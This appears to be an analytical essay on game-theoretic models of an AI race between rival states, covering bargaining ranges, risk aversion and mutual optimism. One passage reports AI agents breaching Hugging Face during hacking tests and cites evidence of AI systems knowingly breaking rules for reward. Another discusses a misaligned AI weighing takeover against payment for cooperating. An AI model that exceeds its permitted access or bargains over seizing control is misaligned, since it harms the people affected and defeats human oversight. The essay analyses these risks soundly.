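Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on that scale. These estimates cover the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas in the model all of the danger comes from racing and pausing is safe. A deal that still left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would remove only 10 percentage points of risk. With both values of $L$ at 1, the range would then be 0.3 wide instead of 0.45.

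Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the danger, and the incidents of 2026 give only limited evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the incident in August.

Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation, along with reports from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The Hugging Face case shows that a leading developer failed to contain its agents, but not that competition caused the failure, because no similar developer was running the same tests without rivals. The failure also happened during a test of hacking skill, and it was far from a permanent loss of control.

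### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

These losses make a deal worthwhile, but a deal is harder to keep if each side would gain by racing while the other holds back. Abraham and colleagues model this with two countries, each choosing either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In their model, one of the countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to do so gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. At equal speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either or both accelerate, both lose $c$ because of the added danger.

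Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected reward by $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$. Suppose $A$ is 1, $B$ is 0.2 and $x$ is 0.25, so the gain is 0.2. What one country expects then depends on whether $c$ is below or above 0.2:

| What the countries do | Danger costs 0.1 | Danger costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 0.7 | 0.5 |
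| Both accelerate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the smaller danger, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate and end up with 0.5 each, though they could have had 0.6 if both had held back. With the larger danger, each country does best by making the same choice it expects the rival to make. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and others call it a trust dilemma because the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

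In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, the two countries prefer mutual restraint to a race. To keep a deal in a prisoner's dilemma, each country needs a penalty or reward that makes breaking it unattractive, whereas in a trust dilemma, each mainly needs to be sure that the other is holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace over many rounds and earn income from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. The temptation to race is stronger when AGI is more likely to arrive in the current round, because the income from ordinary AI then counts for less. With the smaller danger in the table and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country holds back if doing so earns it at least about 0.011 more from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, holding back has to earn it 0.1 more.

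Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which well-informed states would race only if they expected others to. They accept the usual assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will and nobody could hold it to earlier promises. But a state whose rival was about to gain such a lead would have reason to risk war to prevent it. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own builders if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI could give a decisive lead only by improving extremely fast, which is when control is hardest to keep. Even an AI that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power within the winning country.

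Their argument supports a larger $c$, but a decisive advantage also makes losing worse, so the gap between $A$ and $B$ grows too. A government that fears domination by its rival more than loss of control would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the prisoner's dilemma as the case for racing and reject that case. They argue that racing increases various dangers, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

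Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be worse than defeat and work out when each choice makes sense. Their two states either race, with the 15 per cent risk, or pause, with none. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. They call this world Preemption.
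- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does, which they call Trust.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

A fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time at equal speed, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause even if the other state races. But if the leader pauses, racing raises the other state's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, so it races and could still cause a catastrophe that harms both.

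A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. If the loser would get 30 per cent as much as the winner, Trust replaces Preemption at about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues find the same effect when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern with a different model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. When the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' ongoing profits are all low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate values, the firms may race or pace themselves, and at high values only pacing is stable. So the disagreement over the prisoner's dilemma is mostly about how large the danger is relative to the winner's advantage, and nobody can measure either yet.

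### Losses count only as the rivals see them

In all these models, rivals act on the losses they expect, which may be far from the real ones. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, with a real risk of 15 per cent and both values of $L$ at 1, A demands at least half the prize if it believes that racing is safe. B, which sees the danger, would let A have up to 0.725 of it. The range of deals both would accept is then half as wide as when both see the danger, and every deal in it gives A at least as much as B. If both believe racing is safe, the danger adds nothing to the range, although a race would still waste 0.45 on average. Rivals who overestimate the danger see more room for a deal than there is.

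Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues model rivals who disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly perceive it. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. They admit that public concern does not necessarily change policy. Rendall and colleagues describe an American government in 2026 that seeks dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. The deal that the United States and China would accept depends more on their leaders' beliefs than on the polls.

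Outsiders' losses don't widen the range, and this matters most when the rivals are companies. A catastrophe that destroyed a company would cost its shareholders the value of their shares, however many other people died. If the people who run the company think only of the shareholders, their $L$ is close to 0, and with a 15 per cent risk the danger adds about 0.15 to the range. Two governments that counted the deaths of their own citizens could easily have three times as much to save. Gan's common rule also leaves out outsiders. It maximizes what the labs expect to receive and ignores their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt, so even labs that followed it perfectly might go faster than the public would want.

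Future people are in the same position as outsiders. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and some philosophers think this would be the largest part of the loss. A leader who counts only living citizens might put $L$ at 2, while one who also counts future people might put it at 200 and refuse to race under almost any conditions.

### Is winning worth the risk?

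Some writers think a race would do little damage, or that winning is worth the damage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to spend more time on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. If he is right, the loser of a race could still deter the winner, and there would be less to gain by winning.

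Even if Aschenbrenner is right that racing is better for the United States than letting China win, it doesn't follow that racing is better than a deal. His argument works against a deal only if no deal could give the United States as much as it expects from a race, or if China would break the deal.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan needs too many things to go right. The United States might lose the race. If it were winning, China would have to refrain from attacking, and Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. An American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States, and Aschenbrenner himself fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent.

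They also question whether there is a race to win. China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that talk of a race could push it to try. They propose that the United States do more safety research and share the results, much as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

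Their evidence about China is weaker than their case against Aschenbrenner's plan. A government racing in secret would also look relaxed in public, so Beijing's statements will not reassure American officials who suspect a secret race. But the case for sharing safety research doesn't depend on China's intentions, because the United States would also suffer if a Chinese project lost control of its AI.

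## How do a deal, a fair lottery and a fight compare for risk-averse rivals?

The gains from a deal discussed so far come only from avoiding losses such as wasted money, sabotage or an AI catastrophe. Rivals who dislike risk also gain because a deal gives them a sure share instead of a gamble. Fearon points out that if both sides are risk-averse, they prefer some deals to a war even if fighting would do no damage and use up no resources.

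### One prize and three gambles

Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100 and are equally likely to win. If they don't divide it, they face one of three gambles:

- A fair lottery, whose winner gets all 100.
- A fight that destroys 30. The winner gets 70 and the loser gets nothing.
- A fight that leaves the prize whole but carries a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both get nothing. Each rival then gets 100 with a probability of 35 per cent.

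On average, a rival gets 50 from the lottery and 35 from either fight.

A rival's certainty equivalent is the sure amount it values as much as a given gamble, and so the smallest share it would accept instead of that gamble. For a risk-neutral rival, this equals the gamble's average payoff, which is 50 for the lottery and 35 for the fight.

Suppose a risk-averse rival's utility is the square root of its share. The whole prize of 100 then gives a utility of 10 and a share of 25 gives 5, so the first quarter of the prize adds as much utility as the other three quarters. The fair lottery gives an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as a certain share of 25. The fight that destroys 30 gives ½ × √70, or about 4.18, the same as a certain 17.5. The fight that risks a catastrophe gives 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, the same as a certain 12.25.

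B has the same certainty equivalents as A, so B will let A have anything up to 100 minus that amount. These are the shares for A that both would accept, along with the results for rivals who like risk, whose utility is the square of their share:

| Utility of a share | Instead of a fair lottery | Instead of a fight that destroys 30 | Instead of a fight with a 30% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
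| The share itself (risk-neutral) | Only 50 | 35 to 65 | 35 to 65 |
| Its square root (risk-averse) | 25 to 75 | 17.5 to 82.5 | 12.25 to 87.75 |
| Its square (risk-seeking) | None | About 49.5 to 50.5 | None |

If the alternative is a fair lottery, risk-neutral rivals gain nothing by compromising. An even split only matches the lottery, and under any other division one of them would prefer the lottery. The argument that compromise beats a lottery therefore depends entirely on risk aversion. If the alternative is a fight, even risk-neutral rivals have a range of divisions, 30 wide, that both prefer to fighting.

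Both fights are worth 35 on average, but risk-averse rivals find the possible catastrophe worse than the certain destruction. With a square-root utility, winning 70 instead of 100 lowers their utility fairly little, while a higher chance of getting nothing lowers it a lot. Losing control of an AI would leave them with nothing, so cautious rivals have more room for a deal than the average loss suggests.

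### Value saved and risk removed

An even split gives each rival 50. For a risk-neutral rival, this is 15 more than the fight that destroys 30 is worth, and the whole gain comes from avoiding that destruction. For a risk-averse rival, it is 25 more than the fair lottery is worth, and the whole gain comes from removing risk. A risk-averse rival values the fight at 17.5, so it gains 32.5 by settling instead of fighting, which is less than 40, the sum of the other two gains.

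The sum is too high because the two gains overlap. If the risk-averse rivals first replace the fight with a fair lottery, nothing is wasted, and the value of the gamble to each rises from 17.5 to 25, a gain of 7.5. Replacing the lottery with an even split then adds another 25 for each.

They could also take the steps in the other order. If they agreed to share whatever the fight left over, each would have a sure 35, a gain of 17.5. If they also avoided destroying the 30, each would gain another 15. The total gain is 32.5 either way, but avoiding waste accounts for 7.5 of it in the first order and 15 in this one. Waste matters less to a risk-averse rival with only a half chance of the prize than to one that is sure of its share.

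Waste alone creates a range 30 wide and risk aversion alone creates one 50 wide, but together they create a range 65 wide, not 80. Adding the full waste of a race to the full value of certainty would therefore count some of the benefit of an AI deal twice.

### Rivals who like to gamble

A rival whose utility is the square of its share values half the prize at only a quarter of the whole. If the prize is 100, a fair lottery gives it an expected utility of ½ × 100² = 5,000, the same as a sure share of 70.7. Two such rivals would together need more than 141 to do as well as they would in the lottery, so no division of the prize would satisfy both.

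Even gamblers can agree on a division if the fight destroys enough. The fight that destroys 30 is worth about 49.5 to each, which leaves a range of acceptable divisions about one point wide. If it destroyed only 25, each would demand about 53 and no division would satisfy both. The same is true if the fight carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of certain destruction, because each rival then demands about 59. Gamblers care more about the size of the win than about how often they get it, so the risk of catastrophe restrains them less than certain destruction does, though it does more to help cautious rivals settle.

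Rivals with a milder taste for gambling may still have deals that both prefer to war. The Florida State University lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* give an example in which Nation 1 has a 40 per cent chance of winning and war costs each side a fifth of the utility of total victory. If both nations are risk-neutral, they prefer any deal that gives Nation 1 between 0.2 and 0.6 of the prize. If utility is the share raised to the power 1.5, that range shrinks to about 0.34–0.46, and if utility is the square of the share, no such deal exists.

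Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent with preferences like these. It wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size, so it would prefer an even chance of all the matter it could reach to a guarantee of half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A rival that regards a divided prize as worthless is a more extreme case. Someone who wants a holy city whole gets nothing from half of it, and so would prefer any gamble with some chance of the whole city to a guarantee of half.

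### When one side is stronger

Now suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning the fight that destroys 30. If both rivals are risk-neutral, the fight is worth 63 to A and 7 to B. A refuses both an even split and a fair lottery, since each is worth only 50 to it. B would welcome either. Both rivals would accept a deal that gives A between 63 and 93.

Risk aversion doesn't make A accept an even split here. With square-root utility, the fight is worth 56.7 to A and 0.7 to B, so both would accept any deal that gives A between 56.7 and 99.3. That range is wider than for risk-neutral rivals, but half of the added deals give B less than it would accept if it were risk-neutral.

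When A's advantage is smaller, whether it accepts an offer can depend on whether B proposes a split or a lottery. A risk-neutral A accepts either an even split or a fair lottery as long as its chance of winning a fight is below about 71 per cent. A risk-averse A accepts the split up to about 85 per cent, but the lottery only up to about 60 per cent. So if its chance is 70 per cent, it would take half the prize for certain but refuse to toss a coin for the whole. Winning the toss would give it 100 instead of the 70 it would get by winning a fight, but its chance of winning anything would fall from 70 to 50 per cent, and the larger prize matters little to a risk-averse rival.

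A risk of catastrophe for both sides also makes the stronger rival more willing to compromise. If the fight has a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of destroying 30 of the prize, a risk-averse A with a 90 per cent chance of beating B values the fight at about 39.7. A would then accept an even split, but still not a fair lottery.

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) report an experiment in which two people competed for a prize they could not divide. Beforehand, they could agree to settle it by a fair coin flip and avoid the costs of conflict. In theory, people of similar strength agree to the flip and a much stronger player prefers to fight. The option prevented some conflicts between similar players, but it also reduced conflict between very unequal ones, which the theory did not predict. Some strong players apparently accepted worse odds than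 they would have had in a fight. A government with a large lead in AI would have far more to give up than these players did, so it may be less accommodating.

### Drawing lots at the odds of war

A strong rival that refuses a fair lottery could accept an unequal one. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell proposes that rivals allocate an indivisible prize by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would. In the example, A would hold 90 of the 100 tickets and B the other ten, and the winner would get 100 instead of the 70 it would get from a fight.

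Both sides prefer a lottery to a fight with the same odds, whatever their attitude to risk, because the winner gets more. The two gamblers who could not agree on any division in place of a lottery would both prefer an even draw, worth 70.7 to each, to a fight that destroys 30 and is worth 49.5 to each. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument also covers risk-seeking states. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war, because the real obstacle is that the loser may not honour the draw.

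He compares the lottery to arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute would rather go to an arbitrator than to court if their chances of winning are about the same, because arbitration is cheaper. But arbitration is worth having only if it binds the loser, who could otherwise sue.

Suppose two equally strong rivals hold a fair draw and B loses, leaving it with nothing. If B can still fight with even odds and the fight would destroy 30, fighting is worth 17.5 to B if it is risk-averse, 35 if it is risk-neutral and 49.5 if it likes risk. In every case B does better to ignore the draw and fight. An even split avoids this problem while the two stay equally strong, because each already has 50 and would get less by fighting.

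The rivals could give the loser a consolation share so that it doesn't fight. A risk-neutral loser would need 35, which leaves 65 for the winner. But a loser who likes risk would need 49.5, which leaves the winner 50.5, so the lottery would be almost the same as an even split. Rivals who like risk, who most want a lottery, are therefore also the least likely to honour it.

Drawing lots seems more promising for settling a small part of a larger deal. For example, two governments could share the income and computing power of a joint AI project equally, and draw lots only to decide which would host it or appoint its first director. The loser of the draw would still have too much to lose by fighting.

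### Are AI rivals risk-averse?

The best-known argument that rivals are, or should be, risk-averse is based on abundance. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler considers what would happen if AI multiplied the available resources a thousandfold. Two parties dividing a fixed stock have opposite interests. If the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, each will become vastly richer with either 50 or 90 per cent of it, so neither has much reason to risk a conflict for the larger share. Drexler made the same case in a 2018 talk, and he thinks that leaders who understood it in advance might reconsider their policies.

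Drexler uses logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose each rival already has wealth of 1, and the loser of a fair lottery keeps it. The winner has $1 + P$, where $P$ is the size of the prize. With logarithmic utility, the lottery is worth as much as a sure wealth of $\sqrt{1 + P}$, so each rival's certainty equivalent is a share of the prize equal to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + P} - 1}{P}.$$

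If the prize is as large as what each rival already has ($P = 1$), the certainty equivalent is about 41 per cent of the prize, and both rivals prefer any split between 41–59 and 59–41 to the lottery. If the prize is a thousand times as large, the certainty equivalent is about 3 per cent, and both prefer almost any split to the lottery.

The size of the prize has this effect only because the rivals already have something of their own. If they started with nothing and had the square-root utility of the earlier example, they would both accept shares between 25 and 75 per cent whether the prize was 100 or 100,000.

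Drexler thinks most people would care far more about going from \$100,000 a year to \$200,000 than from \$100 million to \$200 million, though the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. His argument is therefore strongest before the wealth arrives, while the parties still judge it from their present position. Once rich, they could start quarrelling over the next doubling.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, raises a related worry. As people get richer, they satisfy their easier wants and spend the rest on things they can never have enough of. These remaining wants may be linear, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much, or even convex, like those of Tomasik's agent. They may also be petty. Someone might want to collect galaxies like stamps, or to have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

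Two rivals with linear wants are in the risk-neutral row of the table. They would still want to avoid a fight, but a deal would be no better for them than a fair lottery unless they found a use of the resources that suited both. Forethought doubts that they often could. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no single act of worship serves both gods. Either of them could trade more profitably with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Forethought also suggests that the timing of a deal matters, because people who bargained now might be content with the cheap things they want most, but might be hard to satisfy if they waited until they were rich.

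There is little evidence on how wealth changes people. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires, who own about \$16 trillion, give away about \$50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. They see this as weak evidence that even enormous wealth would not make people much more altruistic. The figure also suggests that billionaires find plenty of other uses for another billion, though it doesn't show how large a gamble they would take to get it.

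Rivals who disagree about values may have diminishing returns even apart from consumption, because each cares about some of its goals more than others. Tomasik describes a race to control the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance and values victory at 100, so the race is worth 50 to each before counting any losses from racing. But the ecologists care more about some species than others, so the welfarists could remove the animals the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that a compromise like this could be worth 60 to each side, because each would have its most important concerns met first and lose less by giving up the others.

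#### Dominance and loss

States might care more about their position relative to each other than about how much they have. Drexler accepts that a desire for status limits his argument and that a desire for power over others is a bigger problem for it. To see why, suppose each rival in the model cares only about finishing ahead, which is worth 1, while a tie is worth ½ and finishing behind is worth 0. Neither then minds that a fight destroys 30, because a winner with 70 is still ahead of a loser with nothing. Two equal rivals have no reason to prefer an even split to a fight, and whichever rival was left behind by any other division would refuse it. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, no division suits both, because A will not accept a tie and B will not accept finishing behind when a fight gives it a 10 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

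If a fight between two equal rivals carried a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that left nobody ahead, it would be worth 0.35 to each, and both would then prefer a tie. So dominance-seekers might settle if they feared losing control of the AI, but not merely because they were wasting money.

Governments may also gamble to avoid a loss. Many people who prefer a sure gain to a gamble will choose a gamble over a sure loss, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made central to their prospect theory. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what a party expects to have. Suppose a government that has long led in technology expects to get 70 of a prize worth 100, and the pain it feels from a shortfall equals the square root of the shortfall. A fight that destroys 30 gives it an even chance of getting the remaining 70 or nothing, so its average pain is ½ × √70.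 A sure shortfall of 17.5 would feel just as bad. The government therefore demands at least 52.5 and would rather fight than accept an even split.

A rival that expected nothing and valued gains in the same way would accept as little as 17.5. If both rivals count on 70, they demand 105 between them and no deal is possible. If only one does, both would accept any deal that gives it between 52.5 and 82.5. If people in a country talk publicly about it as the natural winner of an AI race, its leaders could therefore become harder to satisfy, even if nobody changes their estimate of the odds.

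#### When the rival is an AI

Developers might be able to choose an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI that might try to seize control. If the AI is risk-neutral and puts its chance of success at 50 per cent, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it cooperative. The paper proposes training AI to be risk-averse, with the utility function $1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value to the AI. Its utility never rises above 1.

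With $\alpha = 0.01$, an AI that thought humans had a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise would cooperate for about \$394, because a universe is worth hardly more to it than a few hundred dollars. If $\alpha$ were ten thousand times smaller, it would take about \$3.94 million. No payment would work if the AI thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to keep their promise.

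Nobody has shown that developers can reliably train an AI to be risk-averse, and there is no way to train a government to be. According to the paper, risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. But the humans who lead AI projects or great powers may be unusually willing to take risks, since cautious people are less likely to seek such positions. The case for a deal is therefore safer if it relies on what a fight would destroy and treats risk aversion as a bonus. Those losses alone give even risk-neutral rivals a bargaining range of 35 to 65.

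### The cautious side usually gets less

Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both rivals prefer to fighting, and it also affects which deal they reach. Suppose A is risk-neutral, B is risk-averse, each is equally likely to win, and a fight destroys 30. The Nash solution then gives A about 61 and B about 39, whereas two risk-neutral rivals would get 50 each. B still does much better than by fighting, which it values the same as a sure 17.5, but A has the stronger bargaining position because it is less afraid of the talks failing.

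A bargainer who is more averse to every risk does worse against any given opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, credit this general result to work by Alvin Roth, Richard Kihlstrom and David Schmeidler from 1979 and 1981. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, but uses a different model, in which each player chooses how tough to be and more toughness makes a breakdown more likely.

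Rausser and Simon argue that the result is fragile, because a bargainer's strength depends on how they feel about gambles that could end in breakdown or a very bad deal. Someone can be more cautious than their counterpart about almost every other gamble and still be the tougher negotiator. A head of government who avoids risks with the economy could drive a hard bargain over AI if the prospect of a race did not frighten them.

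Risk aversion can even be an advantage if the deal itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that when an agreement might leave one side worse off than no agreement would, a more risk-averse player can get better terms. Suppose B would have a sure 30 without a deal, and the deal has a 20 per cent chance of failing and leaving B with nothing. A risk-neutral B would accept the deal if it gave B at least 37.5 when it succeeds, but a B with square-root utility would need about 46.9.

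In an AI race, refusing a deal is usually a gamble too, so caution will tend to weaken a rival's bargaining position. Caution could instead strengthen the position of a rival that was safe without a deal, for example because it had nuclear weapons that no AI could disable, if the deal required it to rely on an untested joint AI system.

The Nash solution suggests that a risk-averse rival should hide its caution. But the economist Osborne describes a bargaining model in which neither side fully knows the other and each waits for the other to give in. In that model, a party that becomes more risk-averse can leave its opponent worse off, and a party may gain by appearing more risk-averse than it is. So a government that fears an AI race can't be sure that hiding its fear will get it a better deal.

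## What if both sides expect to win?

In most of the examples so far, the rivals agreed on the odds. Now let each make its own estimate. A puts its chance of winning at $p_A$, and B puts its own chance at $p_B$. A then refuses any share below $p_A - c_A$, and B refuses any share below $p_B - c_B$. No division can satisfy both if these demands add up to more than the whole prize, which happens when

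$$p_A + p_B > 1 + c_A + c_B.$$

Two sides are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, but this rules out a deal only when the excess is larger than the total cost of fighting. If A puts its chance at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6 and a fight would cost each of them 0.1, A will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize and B no less than 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, so no deal exists.

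Bargaining can fail even when only one side expects to win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.35 and B puts its own at 0.9, they demand 0.25 and 0.8, which again add up to more than the whole. But two rivals who each expect to win can settle. If both put their chances at 0.55, each demands 0.45, and both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 than fight.

A more destructive fight can make a deal possible again. Suppose the estimates are still 0.7 and 0.6, but a fight destroys 30 per cent of the prize instead of each side losing 0.1. A now expects 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from fighting and B expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. These add up to 0.91, so both sides would accept any deal that gives A between 0.49 and 0.58. Optimism also increases the loss each side expects from the destruction, because a side that is confident of winning expects to own what the fight ruins. A expects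 to lose 0.21 and B expects to lose 0.18, a total of 0.39, although the fight destroys only 0.3. With these estimates, a deal exists if a fight destroys at least about 23 per cent of the prize. If it destroys more than half, a deal exists even if both sides are certain they would win.

A shared fear of losing control of AI has the same effect. If both rivals believe that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe as bad as winning is good, A expects 0.445 from racing and B expects 0.36, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

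### From Blainey to the theorists

The idea goes back to the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. According to Simon & Schuster, which publishes an updated edition of his book, Blainey studied more than 200 years of conflict and reported in 1973 that the leaders on each side usually expected to defeat the other. In the remaining wars, one side expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat.

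A leader can judge the odds correctly and still lose a war, since a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning loses four times in ten. But if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent, at least one of them is wrong. Blainey's finding is weaker as evidence that optimism causes war, because leaders may have been just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully.

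Donald Wittman extended the idea in 1979 to explain why wars end. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and once their estimates agree, they can settle. A race over AI would also teach the rivals about each other. But if a lead in AI grows quickly, the leader might no longer need a deal by the time they agree on the odds.

### Can rational rivals both be optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that two rational sides cannot go to war because both expect to win, since each would take the other's willingness to fight as evidence of strength.

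They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. A naive Alice would play with a 4, because it beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, and if both play only with a 5 or a 6, a 5 can at best tie. Each should then play only with a 6, but two 6s tie and both players lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

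Their theorem applies this reasoning to war. It assumes that both sides draw every conclusion their information supports, and that they have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if neither had private information. Suppose they sometimes go to war. Whenever they do, A expects at least as much from war, after costs, as from the settlement, so this is also true on average across all those cases. The same goes for B. Because they share a prior, they calculate these averages with the same probabilities, so their average chances of winning add up to exactly 1, as do their average shares in the settlement. War would then have to give the two sides at least 1 between them after costs, which is impossible.

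Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem still holds if leaders ignore unwelcome news, although it can fail if they rule out the truth. It can also fail if the two sides start with different beliefs for reasons other than private information.

#### The reply

Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, that optimism can cause war through the offers that rational sides make. In their model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a rival that is unhappy with its present share. Suppose A makes the offer to B, which has a 0.75 chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 0.25 chance if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so a strong B accepts a share of 0.65 or more and a weak B accepts 0.15 or more.

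If A offers 0.65, it keeps 0.35 for certain. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 half the time and otherwise gets a fight worth 0.15 to it, for an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer, and a strong B goes to war. A puts its chance of winning at 0.5 and a strong B puts its own at 0.75. These add up to 1.25, which is more than 1.2, so the condition for failure holds.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of model. When B refuses the low offer, A learns that B is strong. A would then be willing to offer 0.65, but the rules of the game don't allow it. Fey and Ramsay argued that if the two countries had a hotline, one of them would always call with an acceptable proposal before the fighting began.

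Slantchev and Tarar answer that if B could have three or more levels of strength, A might still be optimistic enough after one refusal to make another offer that is too low. They also work out that if A could always reopen the talks instead of fighting, A would never have to concede anything, because B could never start a war without A's consent.

Slantchev and Tarar, like Fey and Ramsay, assume rational sides with a common prior, but the two pairs disagree about whether one side can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's 2007 framework, war requires both sides to stand firm, and either can choose the settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which two equal rivals would each get 0.25 from a war, and the settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second would rather fight but has to accept 0.2 because the first chooses to negotiate.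 Fey and Ramsay's theorem also assumes that the terms of the settlement don't depend on how the sides behave in the crisis. Slantchev and Tarar show that enough optimism leads to war if either this assumption or the one about imposing peace is dropped.

Fey and Ramsay defended the 2007 assumptions as a thought experiment, designed so that only mutual optimism could cause a war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they then let either side start a war. They count the sides as mutually optimistic only if their demands add up to more than the prize, the condition at the start of this section. They found that war can occur without mutual optimism, and that mutually optimistic sides can settle.

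In the example above, war can occur without mutual optimism. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is strong. A's estimate of its own chance of winning is then only 0.4, and the two sides' estimates add up to 1.15, so both would prefer a deal that gives B between 0.65 and 0.7 to a fight. But the low offer is worth slightly more to A on average (0.36) than the safe one (0.35), so A makes the low offer, and if B is strong, it fights. Fey and Ramsay conclude that optimism on one side is a better warning sign of war than optimism on both.

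The reply fits rivals over AI better than the theorem does, because no company or government needs its rival's consent to speed up, so a rival that prefers peace cannot impose it. The dice game is still useful. A government that sees a well-informed rival choose to race should lower its estimate of its own chances, unless it suspects a bluff. But this advice assumes a common prior, which rivals over AI may not have.

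### What rivals over AI disagree about

Rival governments could disagree about who is ahead today. Donald Trump says the United States leads China and will continue to. Rendall and colleagues say existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often off target. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already hacked its systems.

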